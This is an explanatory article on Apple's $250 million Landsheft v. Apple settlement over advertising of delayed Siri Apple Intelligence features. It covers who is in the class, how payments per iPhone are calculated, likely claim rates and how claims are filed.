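# Apple's $250 million Siri settlement: who is covered, what it pays and when

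## What was the lawsuit about, and how did it end in a settlement?

*Landsheft v. Apple Inc.* is a consumer lawsuit in the federal court for the Northern District of California (No. 5:25-cv-02668-NW). iPhone buyers accused Apple of advertising an AI-powered version of Siri that the phones did not have when Apple sold them. Apple denies wrongdoing but agreed in May 2026 to pay $250 million to end the case. Judge Noël Wise gave the agreement preliminary approval on 17 July 2026, which allowed the claims process to start. Buyers have until 21 December 2026 to file a claim, and they will be paid only if the judge also gives final approval.

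The case is a class action, a lawsuit in which a few named people sue on behalf of everyone with similar claims. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover the part of a phone's price they blame on a misleading advert, but the total across millions of phones is worth a long lawsuit. Before a class action can go to trial on everyone's behalf, a judge has to certify the class, which means finding that the members' claims have enough in common to be decided together.

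A class settlement can bind members even though most of them never meet the lawyers who negotiate for them, so federal rules require a judge to approve it. The judge first reviews the terms. Members then get notice and a chance to object or opt out before the judge decides whether the settlement is fair. Those who stay in give up their own claims over the same facts, even if they never ask for their share.

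### What Apple showed in 2024

On 10 June 2024, at its annual developer conference, Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for iPhone, iPad and Mac. Many were tools for rewriting text, summarising messages and generating pictures. Apple also announced changes to Siri. Some were modest: Siri would cope better when users stumbled over words, accept typed requests, and answer questions about how to use the phone.

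The other, more ambitious features would let Siri draw on the emails, messages and other material on a person's phone (which Apple called "personal context"), take account of what was on the screen, and carry out tasks inside apps. In its press release, Apple (2024) gave the example of a user who asks "When is Mom's flight landing?" Siri would find the flight details on the phone, check them against live flight tracking and give an arrival time. The plaintiffs call this promised upgrade "Enhanced Siri", while the settlement papers use the phrase "Siri Apple Intelligence features".

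Apple's statements about timing became important to both sides. At the end of the release, Apple said that Apple Intelligence would arrive in a test version that autumn and that some features would follow "over the course of the next year". It described the ambitious Siri functions mostly in the future tense, but the picture captions used the present: "Siri can now take hundreds of new actions in and across apps". Careful readers could work out the schedule. The day after the announcement, Axios' *AI may have just had its iPhone moment* (2024) told readers to expect a somewhat more capable Siri in the autumn, and the functions that relied on personal data and screen content over the following year.

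Apple announced the iPhone 16 on 9 September 2024 and began selling it on 20 September, with the slogan "Hello, Apple Intelligence". The phones initially shipped without any Apple Intelligence features, which Apple began delivering by software update on 28 October.

The best-known advertising was a campaign with the actor Bella Ramsey. Berger, in the trade magazine Campaign Asia, described three short films, each showing a different AI feature helping Ramsey out of an awkward moment. Apple later delivered the features in two of them, email summaries and automatically made photo films. In the third, "More Personal Siri", Ramsey sees a man approaching, can't remember his name, and asks Siri whom they met at Café Grenel a couple of months earlier. Siri supplies the name, Zac Wingate, in time for Ramsey to greet him as if they had remembered it.

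Small print at the bottom of the screen gave autumn 2024 as the date for Apple Intelligence and added that "some features and languages will be coming over the next year". Clarkson Law Firm's *Second Consolidated Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) argues that no reasonable viewer would take "some features" to mean the one feature the whole commercial was about. It also alleges that Apple ran the commercial online, in cinemas, and during baseball playoff and American football broadcasts.

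### The delay of March 2025

On 7 March 2025 Apple told John Gruber, who writes the blog Daring Fireball, and other outlets that the personalised Siri would be late. The full statement, in TechRadar's *Apple officially delays the AI-infused Siri and admits, ‘It’s going to take us longer than we thought’*, begins with the improvements Apple had already made: a more conversational Siri, typed requests, product knowledge and a link to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Apple then named two features that were not ready, Siri's awareness of personal context and its ability to act within and across apps. It expected to release them "in the coming year".

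Apple also withdrew the Siri commercial. It did so on the day of the announcement, according to a 9to5Mac report quoted by Gruber (2025), but the plaintiffs say the commercial was removed from YouTube three days later, on 10 March. The difference doesn't affect the claims, because the commercial had been public for months by either date.

A week later Bloomberg reported on an internal meeting at which Robby Walker, the senior director in charge of Siri, explained the decision. Walker said the new functions worked properly two-thirds to 80 per cent of the time, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). So Apple had a version by March 2025, though not one it was willing to release. How much existed in June 2024 is disputed. The plaintiffs allege that Apple had no working version when it began the campaign and knew it could not deliver one in 2024 or even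 2025. Their complaint also reports interviews from June 2025 in which Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, disagreed. He said Apple had been confident of delivering the features in December 2024, or in spring 2025 at the latest, and changed course when the first design fell short of its standards. Which account is right would matter a good deal to a fraud claim, but less to claims under consumer-protection statutes, many of which do not require an intent to deceive.

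### The finding on "available now"

Soon afterwards, on 22 April 2025, the National Advertising Division published the result of an inquiry into Apple's wording that it had opened on its own initiative (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims*, 2025). The Division is part of the American advertising industry's system of self-regulation. It reviews national advertising and recommends changes, but it is not a court and cannot award money.

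The inquiry concerned Apple's web page for Apple Intelligence, which had the words "Available Now" at the top, without qualification, above detailed descriptions of features. The division found that a reader would reasonably conclude that all the listed features came with the iPhone 16 at launch, when Apple actually released them in stages between October 2024 and March 2025. It found that the footnotes and small print were neither clear enough nor close enough to the claim to correct that impression. Apple replied that it disagreed about the features users had already received, but would follow the recommendations.

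The division's finding on Siri is less clear. It said publicly that it did not review the "More Personal Siri" video or Apple's other Siri claims, because Apple had permanently dropped the video and revised the other claims during the inquiry. For compliance purposes, it would treat them all as if it had recommended their withdrawal. Yet Clarkson Law Firm quotes a sentence from the full decision, which only subscribers can read, saying that the description of the new Siri beneath "available now" also suggested that the upgrade was part of the iPhone 16 launch, "which it was not". Perhaps the division judged the placement of the Siri text on the page but not the video. The plaintiffs overstate the result when they write that the division found Apple's iPhone 16 marketing "false and misleading". The division's narrower published conclusion was that the availability claims "were not properly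 supported at the time they were first made".

### The claims

Peter Landsheft, a Californian who had paid about $1,153 for an iPhone 16 Pro Max in October 2024, filed the first complaint on 19 March 2025, twelve days after Apple announced the delay. (Some news reports give the year as 2024, but Apple had not yet announced the product in March 2024.) Axios' *Apple sued for false advertising over Apple Intelligence* (2025) reports that his lawyers at Clarkson Law Firm had already sued Google and OpenAI over their AI practices. They made the Ramsey commercial a main exhibit. Landsheft brought claims under California's consumer-protection laws, as well as older kinds of claim such as fraud and breach of contract.

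Other buyers sued as well, and the court joined seven more cases to Landsheft's. On 22 May 2025 it put three law firms in charge of the combined litigation: Clarkson; Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy; and Kaplan Fox & Kilsheimer. On 21 July they filed a single complaint for all the plaintiffs. Clarkson Law Firm's *Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes a complaint of more than 200 pages, with 69 named plaintiffs and 54 causes of action under the consumer laws of nearly every state. The lawyers had vetted hundreds of candidates to find plaintiffs from as many states as possible. Four had dropped out by the time of the settlement, which names 65.

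The plaintiffs allege that they paid a price premium, an extra amount charged because of an advertised feature, and did not get the feature. They do not claim that their phones are broken. Each says that they saw Apple's advertising and would otherwise have paid less for the phone or not bought it. To show that Siri mattered to buyers in general, they cite a November 2024 Morgan Stanley survey in which prospective iPhone buyers wanted an upgraded Siri more than any other Apple Intelligence feature.

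### Apple's defence

On 25 September 2025 Apple asked the judge to dismiss the whole complaint. At that stage of an American lawsuit, the judge decides whether the plaintiffs would have a valid claim if the facts they alleged were true, without weighing evidence.

On the substance, Apple argued that the plaintiffs had exaggerated a delay to a small part of a large product. It wrote in its motion, quoted in iDrop News' *Apple Pushes Back Against ‘Baseless’ Siri Lawsuit*, that it had delivered more than 20 Apple Intelligence features and many hardware improvements, and that "just two" features were late. Apple added that the plaintiffs still used their phones, did not call them defective, and would get the missing Siri functions free in a later update. It also argued that nobody had been misled, since it had said from the beginning that the features would come gradually.

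Apple also made more technical arguments. Fraud claims in federal court must be specific, and Apple said the plaintiffs had not properly explained which statements they had relied on. It also signalled that it would contest class certification. Consumer law differs from state to state, and the plaintiffs hoped to apply California's law to buyers nationwide by relying on clauses in Apple's software licence and media terms. Apple argued that the clauses did not cover these claims. If Apple had won that point, a single nationwide class would have been much harder to get.

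What Apple published in June 2024 supports its point about a gradual rollout, and the Axios report of the time shows that at least some readers understood it. The point is a weaker answer to the words "available now". Even the gradual rollout had a time limit, because features promised in June 2024 "over the course of the next year" were due by the middle of 2025, and Apple told the National Advertising Division that the Siri features would miss their original timeline.

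The argument about the other 20 features depends on what buyers cared about. If most people chose the iPhone 16 for its camera or battery, or because their old phone was worn out, the Siri advertising may have added little to what they paid. But if the personalised Siri was the main attraction, as the plaintiffs say, delivering other features does not answer their complaint. The fact that buyers still use their phones does not help Apple much, because people can overpay for something that works. There was also little precedent. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) reports that both sides remarked on how few consumer class actions there had been about exaggerated AI claims.

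### From mediation to a signed agreement

The plaintiffs filed their opposition to Apple's motion on 6 November 2025, and Apple replied on 3 December. Judge Wise was due to hear arguments on 7 January 2026, according to AppleInsider's *Lawsuit over Apple Intelligence Siri delays is nitpicking, Apple argues* (2025). By that date the two sides had agreed on the outline of a deal.

The parties had begun negotiating while the motion was pending, with the help of Layn Phillips, a retired judge who works as a mediator and could not impose a result. They met with him for a full day on 24 October 2025 but did not reach an agreement. For these talks, the plaintiffs' experts surveyed consumers to estimate how much buyers had overpaid, and Apple handed over documents. At the next session, on 8 December, the parties remained deadlocked on some points until late in the day, when they reached a settlement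 in principle. They told the court on 18 December.

The parties took another four and a half months to sign. The plaintiffs' lawyers used part of that time to check what they had been told. They obtained more internal documents, sent Apple written questions about how and when it had developed the Siri features, and interviewed an Apple employee. Lawyers who settle this early need such checks because they are recommending that millions of people give up their claims before any witness has testified at trial. The parties also still disagreed about some terms. They went back to Phillips for a third full day on 23 March 2026, sent him further written arguments in April, and twice asked the court for more time.

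On 1 May 2026 the plaintiffs filed the last version of their complaint, now on behalf of a nationwide class that matched the deal. On 5 May the parties completed the settlement agreement (Clarkson Law Firm, *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release*, 2026), and the plaintiffs asked Judge Wise to approve it. News of the $250 million settlement spread that week, although the parties had agreed on the core terms in December 2025.

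Apple settled without admitting wrongdoing, which it "has at all times denied and continues to deny." In the agreement, it also denies that the claims were fit for a class action, and says it has delivered more than 20 Apple Intelligence features and expects to deliver further Siri features at no extra cost. Under the agreement, the plaintiffs and their lawyers may publicly describe what they say Apple did but must make clear that these are allegations, and neither side may suggest that anyone has proved them. No court has decided whether Apple's advertising broke the law, because the parties settled before any ruling on Apple's motion to dismiss and before any decision to certify a class for trial.

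## Which iPhone buyers are in the class?

The class takes in almost everyone in the United States who bought an iPhone capable of running Apple Intelligence in the nine and a half months after Apple announced it. Judge Wise set out the exact definition in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). A buyer is in the class if all of these are true:

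- The phone is an iPhone 16, 16e, 16 Plus, 16 Pro, 16 Pro Max, 15 Pro or 15 Pro Max.
- The buyer purchased it in the United States.
- The buyer lives in the United States.
- The purchase took place between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025.
- The buyer did not purchase the phone to resell it.

The settlement papers call the seven models "Eligible Devices" and the period between the two dates the "Class Period". The judge certified the class only for the settlement, so it would cease to exist if the deal fell through. She also kept it as a single class, rejecting a request from five of the plaintiffs to consider subclasses.

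Membership is automatic and does not depend on receiving an email or postcard about the case or having seen the Siri advertising. Someone who bought an iPhone 16 for its camera and had never heard of the new Siri is still in the class, but anyone who files a claim must state that they expected a Siri feature.

### Who is excluded

The order excludes Apple, any company in which Apple has a controlling interest, and Apple's directors, officers and employees. It also excludes Apple's legal representatives, successors and assigns (those who take over its legal rights). Finally, it excludes the judicial officers assigned to the case, their staff, and their immediate families, because a judge should not rule on a settlement that would pay her or her relatives.

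The exclusion for family members applies to relatives of the judge and court staff but not to relatives of Apple's employees, so the husband of an Apple engineer can claim for a phone he bought himself.

The exclusion of employees doesn't specify when someone must have been employed. The definition therefore leaves unclear whether the class includes someone who worked in an Apple shop when they bought their phone but has since left. Contractors are probably included, because the exclusion mentions only employees, whereas the settlement agreement's list of people whom class members can no longer sue includes "employees" and "contractors" separately.

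### Why the iPhone 15 Pro counts and the iPhone 15 does not

When Apple announced Apple Intelligence in June 2024, only the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max could run it. Apple left out the iPhone 15 and 15 Plus, which had an older chip and less memory. Every iPhone 16 model could run the features, including the cheaper 16e, which Apple added in February 2025.

The settlement covers only phones for which Apple promised the Siri upgrade, because the price-premium claim depends on that promise. Someone who bought a standard iPhone 15 in October 2024 may have seen the same commercials as eligible buyers, but is excluded because Apple hadn't promised the upgrade for that model. Buyers of iPads and Macs are also excluded because the lawsuit was about phones, even though Apple Intelligence was meant for some of those devices too.

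Apple began selling the iPhone 15 Pro in September 2023. People who bought one in roughly the first eight months are not in the class, even though their phones can run Apple Intelligence, because they could not have paid more for a feature that Apple had not yet announced.

Some press lists of eligible iPhones are incomplete. Kiplinger's *Some iPhone 15 and 16 Owners Could Get an Apple AI Settlement* omits the iPhone 16e, which the judge's order includes. The 16e had been on sale for only about a month when the class period ended.

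### How the class grew

The class in the July 2025 complaint covered only iPhone 16 models bought from 13 September 2024, the day Apple started taking orders for them. According to *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers widened the class for the settlement by adding the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max, because Apple had also marketed those phones as having Enhanced Siri, and by moving the start of the period back to 10 June 2024, the day of Apple's announcement. The end date stayed at 29 March 2025.

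The three months added by the earlier start date bring in only buyers of the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max, because nobody could order an iPhone 16 before 13 September. The lawyers also added a plaintiff who had bought a 15 Pro Max, which gave these buyers a representative in the case.

The lawyers call the changes "minor" and argue that they brought additional value to the class. The changes clearly helped buyers of the 15 Pro, who would otherwise have received nothing. The benefit to iPhone 16 buyers is less clear, because they now share a fixed sum with more people. Whether they lost money depends on whether Apple agreed to pay more to settle with the extra buyers. The lawyers say they changed the definition early in the settlement process, so the settlement amount may well reflect the change, but the motion has no separate figure for how many phones it added or what they were worth.

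### 37 million phones and 36 million buyers

News reports often confuse two numbers from the court papers, the number of eligible phones sold during the class period and the size of the class. Colin Weir, the plaintiffs' economist, put the number of phones at 37,078,131, which the lawyers describe as an estimate. The class has about 36 million people and organisations, according to a declaration that the lawyers filed about the work of Verita Global, the settlement administrator.

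There are more phones than members because some buyers purchased more than one. The two figures imply an average of about 1.03 phones each, which seems low because many parents buy phones for a whole family and many companies buy them in bulk. Twenty thousand companies with 50 phones each would account for most of the difference between the figures. The figure of 36 million is therefore best treated as approximate.

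ABC's Good Morning America correctly reported about 37 million eligible devices. Open Class Actions' *Apple Intelligence $250M Settlement* gives "approximately 36 million iPhones", but that is the number of buyers. The error changes any calculation by only about 3 per cent, but the distinction is useful because the fund pays for each phone, while Verita sends notices to each buyer.

### Borderline cases

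The definition makes clear whether some unusual purchases qualify, but not others. The official notice refers people who are unsure to Verita, by phone or post, or to the settlement website, which must include questions and answers. AARP's *How to Claim Up to $95 From Apple’s $250 Million Settlement* (2026), which the American organisation for older people updated after claims opened, gives the same phone number, 888-988-8945.

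**A company that bought 50 phones** is in the class if it bought them for use and not for resale. The agreement refers to members that are "entities", and Clarkson Law Firm attached a separate claim form for them. An authorised employee signs that form and adds a list of the phones, whereas an individual has to fill in a form for each phone. AARP also tells readers that businesses can file. Carrying a company phone does not make an employee a member, because the employee did not buy it. A shop that bought phones to sell is not in the class. The agreement does not define resale, so it is less certain whether a firm that rents phones out is covered.

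The phone must have been bought in the United States, but the definition doesn't restrict who sold it, so a phone from a mobile network or an electronics shop counts in the same way as one from Apple. The agreement has no special rule for people who pay their carrier in monthly instalments. The natural reading is that they purchased the phone when they signed the contract, even if they finished paying later. A lease is harder to fit into the definition, since the customer may never own the phone.

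**Buyers who have since sold their phone are still in the class.** The definition doesn't require them to have kept it, and the condition that they bought it "for purposes other than resale" concerns their reason for buying. Someone who used an iPhone 16 for a year and then traded it in can still meet that condition. The parties' draft claim form allows for this. It asks for the serial number, which buyers can find on the box, receipt or invoice, and accepts an Apple Account email address and phone number if they no longer have it. The agreement has no rule about buyers who returned the phone for a refund. They did make a purchase, but they got the whole price back and would have little to complain of.

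**A purchase on 30 March 2025** is one day too late, and the order allows no grace period. The lawyers do not explain in the motion why they chose 29 March as the last day. Apple had announced the Siri delay on 7 March, so the class includes people who bought a phone up to three weeks after the news was public. It is unclear whether a phone ordered on 29 March and received in April qualifies, because the parties did not specify whether the date of purchase means the date of order, payment or delivery.

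The class consists of purchasers, so if an iPhone was a **gift**, the class member is the person who bought it. A mother who bought her son an iPhone 16 for Christmas in 2024 would have to make the claim herself, probably with the serial number from the box or receipt, since the phone will be linked to her son's account. If she gave him the money and he bought the phone, he is the purchaser. His age does not rule him out, because the agreement provides for class members who are minors.

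Owning a covered iPhone isn't enough to be in the Siri settlement class. Apple's earlier settlement over software that allegedly slowed older iPhones used a different test. The notice in *In re Apple Inc. Device Performance Litigation* was addressed to each "United States owner" of a listed phone, which could include someone who had received it as a gift.

On a literal reading of the judge's order, the class includes buyers of **used or refurbished phones**, because the order does not require the phone to be new or the seller to be Apple or an authorised dealer. Someone who bought a second-hand iPhone 15 Pro from a stranger in January 2025 would therefore be covered. But the theory of the lawsuit fits private resales less well, because the plaintiffs' economist calculated the price premium from Apple's sales data, which would not normally include a sale between two users.

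The same phone could also have two buyers within the class period. If one person bought an iPhone 16 in September 2024 and sold it to another in February 2025, both fit the wording, but the claim form allows only one payment per phone, and Verita must reject duplicate claims. The agreement has no rule about which buyer takes priority. The problem does not arise for a 15 Pro that its first owner bought in 2023 and sold in August 2024, because only the second purchase falls within the dates. A buyer of a used phone thus has a reasonable argument for being in the class, but would be safer asking Verita than assuming the claim will succeed.

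The class definition covers people who "reside in the United States" and bought their iPhone there. It excludes a tourist who bought an iPhone in New York and took it home to France, and an American who bought one on holiday in Paris. It is less clear whether it covers someone who lived in Chicago when they bought the phone and moved to Canada a year later. The definition puts "reside" in the present tense and "purchased" in the past, which suggests that the buyer must live in the United States now. But it gives no date for testing residence, and emigrating later does not change a person's connection with the advertising and the sale.

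The claim form does not resolve the question. In the version attached to the agreement, claimants certify when and where they bought the phone, but not where they live. The form asks for a state and ZIP code, which would be awkward for someone with a Canadian address but is not an eligibility rule. Buyers in this position have a reason to contact Verita before the 21 December 2026 deadline even if they care little about the money, because the settlement will bind them if they are in the class and do nothing.

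## How much will each claimant receive?

In November 2026 the lawyers for the class estimated that claimants would probably receive at least $61 for each phone. The exact amount depends on how many valid claims Verita receives by 21 December. The formula caps payments at $95 per phone and sets no minimum.

### The formula

Verita will divide the money left after costs (the "Net Settlement Amount" in the settlement papers) equally among all the phones for which it accepts a claim, up to $95 per phone.

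The settlement agreement that Clarkson Law Firm filed sets a "presumptive payment" of $25 per phone. Verita multiplies $25 by the number of phones with a valid claim and compares the total with the money available. It then lowers or raises every payment in the same proportion ("pro rata") to match the available money, up to the cap.

Suppose $174 million is available and buyers make valid claims for 4 million phones. At $25 each, the payments would total $100 million. The fund holds 1.74 times that much, so the payment per phone rises by the same factor, to $43.50. Dividing $174 million by 4 million gives the same answer, so the $25 starting figure has no effect on what anyone receives.

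The payment could fall below $25 per device if enough people claim, although some news reports presented that amount as guaranteed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), for example, reported in May that owners were eligible for "at least $25" per device.

The settlement pays the same amount for each phone, whatever its price. The plaintiffs' own experts, however, estimated that buyers had overpaid by 5.5 per cent of the price, or $61.06 on a phone of average price (about $1,110). By that estimate, the buyer of an $800 phone lost $44, while Peter Landsheft, who paid about $1,153, lost $63. The five plaintiffs who asked for subclasses complained that the settlement ignored such differences. Judge Wise replied that the Siri features had the same underlying value on every eligible phone. Her reasoning supports a flat payment, but it is hard to reconcile with the experts' estimate, in which the loss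 rises with the price.

### What remains after costs

In *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval*, filed in May 2026, the lawyers listed the most they expected to take out of the fund for each kind of cost. Subtracting those sums from the $250 million gives an estimate of what claimants will share:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Total settlement | $250,000,000 |
| Notices and administration | −$5,444,056 |
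| Lawyers' fees (28 per cent of the fund) | −$70,000,000 |
| Lawyers' expenses | −$600,000 |
| Awards to 65 named plaintiffs, at $2,000 each | −$130,000 |
| **Left for claimants** | **$173,825,944** |

Claimants would thus share about 70 per cent of the $250 million. The figure is provisional because Judge Wise will not decide on the fees, expenses and awards until the final approval hearing. If she allowed the lawyers 25 per cent of the fund, as in Apple's earlier settlement over its watches, claimants would share another $7.5 million. That would add only about $2 per phone if buyers claimed for a tenth of the eligible phones. The number of claims affects the payment per phone much more.

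Interest will probably not add much either. The agreement gives the class any interest the fund earns, but Apple had to pay only $5,444,056 of the $250 million within 30 days of preliminary approval, to cover administration, and it can keep most of the rest until the settlement is final. An appeal could raise the amount a little, because Apple must pay the remainder within a year of final approval even if the appeal is still pending, and the money would then earn interest for the class while the appeal continued. Any tax the fund owes also comes out of the $250 million.

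### Payments at different claim rates

The claim rate is the share of eligible phones for which buyers file a valid claim. The table below shows what the payment per phone would be at several claim rates. These amounts are calculated from the net figure above and the plaintiffs' estimate of 37,078,131 eligible phones, and neither the court nor the lawyers have promised them.

| Claim rate | Phones claimed | Payment per phone | Left over |
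|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.57% | 0.95 million | $95 | $83 million |
| 3.6% | 1.33 million | $95 | $47 million |
| 4.9% | 1.83 million | $95 | almost nothing |
| 7.7% | 2.85 million | $61 | none |
| 10% | 3.71 million | $47 | none |
| 18.8% | 6.95 million | $25 | none |
| 50% | 18.54 million | $9.40 | none |
| 100% | 37.08 million | $4.70 | none |

Once there are enough claims to push the payment below the cap, doubling the number of claims halves the payment. Buyers would have to claim for almost 7 million phones before the payment fell to $25. In May, the Apple newsletter TidBITS calculated nearly the same thresholds, about 7 million claims for $25 and about 1.8 million for $95, according to *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (Lake, 2026).

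Only valid claims qualify for payment, and paying false ones would leave less for honest claimants. If buyers made valid claims for 2.85 million phones and Verita also paid a million false ones, the payment per phone would drop from $61 to about $45.

### How many people usually claim

Most people who could claim money from a large consumer settlement never do. The Northern District of California expects lawyers proposing a settlement to report how similar ones turned out, and the plaintiffs' lawyers chose four. Three were with Apple, over cracked watch screens, slowed-down iPhones and Siri recordings. The fourth was with Google and Huawei over the Nexus 6P phone, whose owners complained of endless restarts and draining batteries.

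| Settlement | Class members | Claim rate | Payment in the Siri advertising case at the same rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Apple Watch | 541,552 | 3.35% | $95 |
| iPhone slowdown | 90,119,272 | 3.6% | $95 |
| Nexus 6P | 500,000 | 18% | $26 |
| Siri privacy | 85 million | 2.57% | $95 |

These rates are mostly based on the number of people rather than phones, but in the Siri advertising case those two numbers are close enough for the comparison to be useful.

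At three of the four rates, the payment would reach the cap and money would be left over. But at a hearing on 8 July 2026, the parties told Judge Wise there was a "low probability" of reaching the cap because so many buyers would hear about the settlement, according to the preliminary approval order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The payment would fall short of the cap only if the claim rate were above 4.9 per cent, which is higher than in any of the three Apple settlements.

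To reach buyers, Verita uses contact details from Apple to send emails and at least two reminders, and it mails postcards to people with no known email address. It also advertises online and offers a partly filled-in claim form. A specialist company, Covalynt, helps it find missing addresses and update outdated ones.

In the iPhone slowdown case, though, few people claimed despite wide notice. Circuit Judge Nguyen wrote in an appeal ruling that the administrator had sent over 90 million emails and more than 5 million postcards. Notices reached about 99 per cent of the people linked to potentially eligible phones, but only 3.6 per cent claimed. Most of the others presumably ignored the message, thought it was a scam, or decided the money was not worth the effort.

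The parties' forecast is more plausible if things besides notice encourage people to claim. The possible $95 payment is almost five times the $20 maximum in the Siri privacy case. The phones are also fairly new, so buyers are more likely to find a receipt or serial number than people who owned an iPhone 6 years earlier.

Only the Nexus 6P case, of the four, had a high claim rate, and it is not an obvious model for this one. Its members had faulty phones, and those who could prove the defect could get up to $325. Someone happy with an iPhone 16 has less of a grievance. But a real defect and a small class don't guarantee a high rate, since the Apple Watch case had both and reached only 3.35 per cent. That figure may not be fully comparable. AARP's *Hey, Siri, How Much Do I Get* (2025) reports that eligible watch owners had to confirm or update their payment details, which suggests a different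 process from filing a claim.

### What the earlier settlements paid

The lawyers' comparison also lists payments per device, giving a starting amount of $25 for the iPhone slowdown case and a maximum of $20 for the Siri privacy case. These are not the amounts claimants finally received.

In the slowdown case, Apple agreed to pay between $310 million and $500 million, depending on the number of claims. AARP's *Are Smartphone Class-Action Lawsuits Worth Your Time?* reports that the administrator approved about 2.3 million claims. Subtracting the $80.6 million in lawyers' fees from the $310 million minimum leaves $229.4 million, or just under $100 per approved claim. Administration and other expenses would reduce this estimate somewhat, but it shows how far a low claim rate can raise a payment above the advertised $25.

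The number of approved claims also suggests that the slowdown case's claim rate of 3.6 per cent is too high for this purpose. That rate would mean about 3.2 million claims, but only 2.3 million were approved, or 2.6 per cent of the class. The higher figure most likely includes claims that the administrator later rejected. If Verita also rejects many claims, a payment estimate based on the number of people who apply will be too low.

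In the Siri privacy settlement, by contrast, payments fell well below the $20 cap. Open Class Actions' *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You* (2026) puts the average at about $8 per device, even though only about 2.19 million of 85.2 million eligible users (2.6 per cent) filed claims. AARP had reported estimates that 3 to 5 per cent would do so.

Claimants got so little partly because the fund was small for the size of the class. Apple paid $95 million for about 85 million people, or $1.12 each, compared with almost $7 for each buyer in the Siri advertising case. Claimants could also ask for payment on up to five devices. After lawyers' fees of $28.5 million, the remaining $66.5 million was enough to pay $8 each for about 8.3 million devices, or nearly four per claimant. Most buyers in the advertising case have only one eligible phone, so payments would be much larger if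 the same small share of people filed claims.

### The lawyers' estimate in November

In their mid-November 2026 fee request, the lawyers in the Siri advertising settlement wrote that claimants would probably receive the full $61.06 that the lawyers' experts said buyers had overpaid, "if not more", as Lake reports. They based this estimate on early claims, which are the best evidence of what claimants will receive. MacRumors (2026) reported the same estimate on 21 November.

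Lake gives no count of claims, but a payment of $61.06 implies that Verita will accept claims for about 2.85 million phones, or 7.7 per cent of the total. That number is an upper limit if the lawyers are right that the payment will be at least $61.06. They did not predict the full $95, which suggests that they expected claims for more than 1.83 million phones, the point at which the payment starts to fall below the cap. That would be a higher claim rate than in the three earlier Apple settlements, much as the parties told the judge in July. The estimate includes the words "if not more", so the payment could still reach the cap.

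The lawyers made the estimate about five weeks before the deadline. Reminder emails and news articles may bring in a late rush, and a million more valid claims than they expected would cut the payment from $61 to about $45. They also had an incentive to estimate high, since a high payment makes a fee request look better. But they could see how many claims had come in, and the judge will know the final total before she decides on their fees. Claimants can therefore reasonably expect between $61 and $95, and $25 now looks unlikely.

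### What happens to money above the cap

If buyers claim for fewer than about 1.83 million phones, Verita can pay $95 for each phone and have money left. At the 3.6 per cent claim rate of the iPhone slowdown case, for example, it would pay $126.8 million for 1.33 million phones, leaving about $47 million.

The settlement fund is non-reversionary, which means that unclaimed money does not return to Apple once the settlement is final. Under the agreement, the two sides must first discuss how to distribute what is left. If it is not practical to give it to class members, it goes to an organisation that both sides choose and the judge approves. Lawyers call such a gift *cy pres*, from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible", because it is meant to help people like the class members. If the two sides cannot agree on a plan, each can put its own proposal to the judge.

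The agreement does not specify which class members would share a further payment. Paying people who have already claimed would be easy because Verita will have their payment details. In the 3.6 per cent example, they would get another $35 per phone, bringing the total for each phone to about $130. Dividing the $47 million among the phones that nobody claimed for would give about $1.30 each, and finding and paying those buyers could use up much of the money.

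One argument against a top-up for existing claimants is that a payment of $130 would be more than twice the average loss that the plaintiffs' experts calculated. The cap would also have little effect if the leftover money usually went to the same people. Buyers who never file a claim also give up their right to sue, and a donation to a consumer organisation might benefit them more than larger payments to other buyers. But a donation would not pay any buyer directly, and the agreement gives priority to class members wherever paying them is practical.

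Judge Wise has kept some control over the choice by requiring the parties to tell the court, before they start paying, if any class member would get more than $95, "to ensure fairness to all Class Members". She almost certainly meant $95 per phone, because the same sentence of her order refers to the "per-device cap", though taken literally the requirement could also cover anyone who receives $61 for each of two phones.

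The parties have not named a recipient for a cy pres gift, which would come from any leftover settlement money. In the Siri privacy case, *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Judge Jeffrey White's final approval order set disclosure requirements in case money remained. The lawyers had to explain how any proposed recipient was connected with the lawsuit and the class members' claims, and disclose any relationship the parties or their lawyers had with it. Those requirements came from the Northern District's guidance on class settlements, which also applies to the Siri advertising case. A charity favoured by one of the law firms would therefore be a poor candidate, and a group that works on misleading technology advertising would be easier to defend.

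### The other Siri settlement

The advertising settlement, which pays a claimant at most $95 per phone, is easily confused with the Siri privacy settlement, which had a total fund of $95 million.

Unlike the advertising settlement, the privacy lawsuit, *Lopez v. Apple*, concerned recordings. It accused Apple of recording private conversations when Siri switched on by mistake and sharing some of the recordings with contractors. It covered people in the United States who owned or bought a Siri device, such as an iPhone, iPad, Apple Watch or HomePod, and whose private conversations Apple obtained in this way between 17 September 2014 and 31 December 2024.

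Claims in the privacy case closed on 2 July 2025. Payments labelled "Lopez v. Apple" began reaching people's accounts on 23 January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *$95M Payout*. Anyone who received about $8 per device at that time was paid from the privacy case, not an early instalment of the advertising settlement.

Some people belong to both classes. For example, someone who bought an iPhone 16 in October 2024 and whose conversation Siri mistakenly recorded that November could have claimed in the privacy case and can still claim for the same phone in the advertising case. The payment formula does not subtract any money they received in the earlier settlement.

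## How is a claim made and checked?

Verita will pay only buyers who file a claim, even if Apple already knows that they bought an eligible phone and where they live. Buyers can fill in the claim form on the official website, SmartphoneAISettlement.com, or post a paper copy to Verita. The deadline is 21 December 2026, and Lake says posted claims must be postmarked by then.

### How Verita finds the buyers

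In its July order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave Apple five business days to send Verita a list of class members with their latest contact details. Apple does not give the list to the plaintiffs' three law firms, which would otherwise have the addresses of some 36 million potential clients. Under the settlement agreement that Clarkson Law Firm filed, Verita must keep the names confidential and may use the contact details only to run the settlement, not for marketing or profiling.

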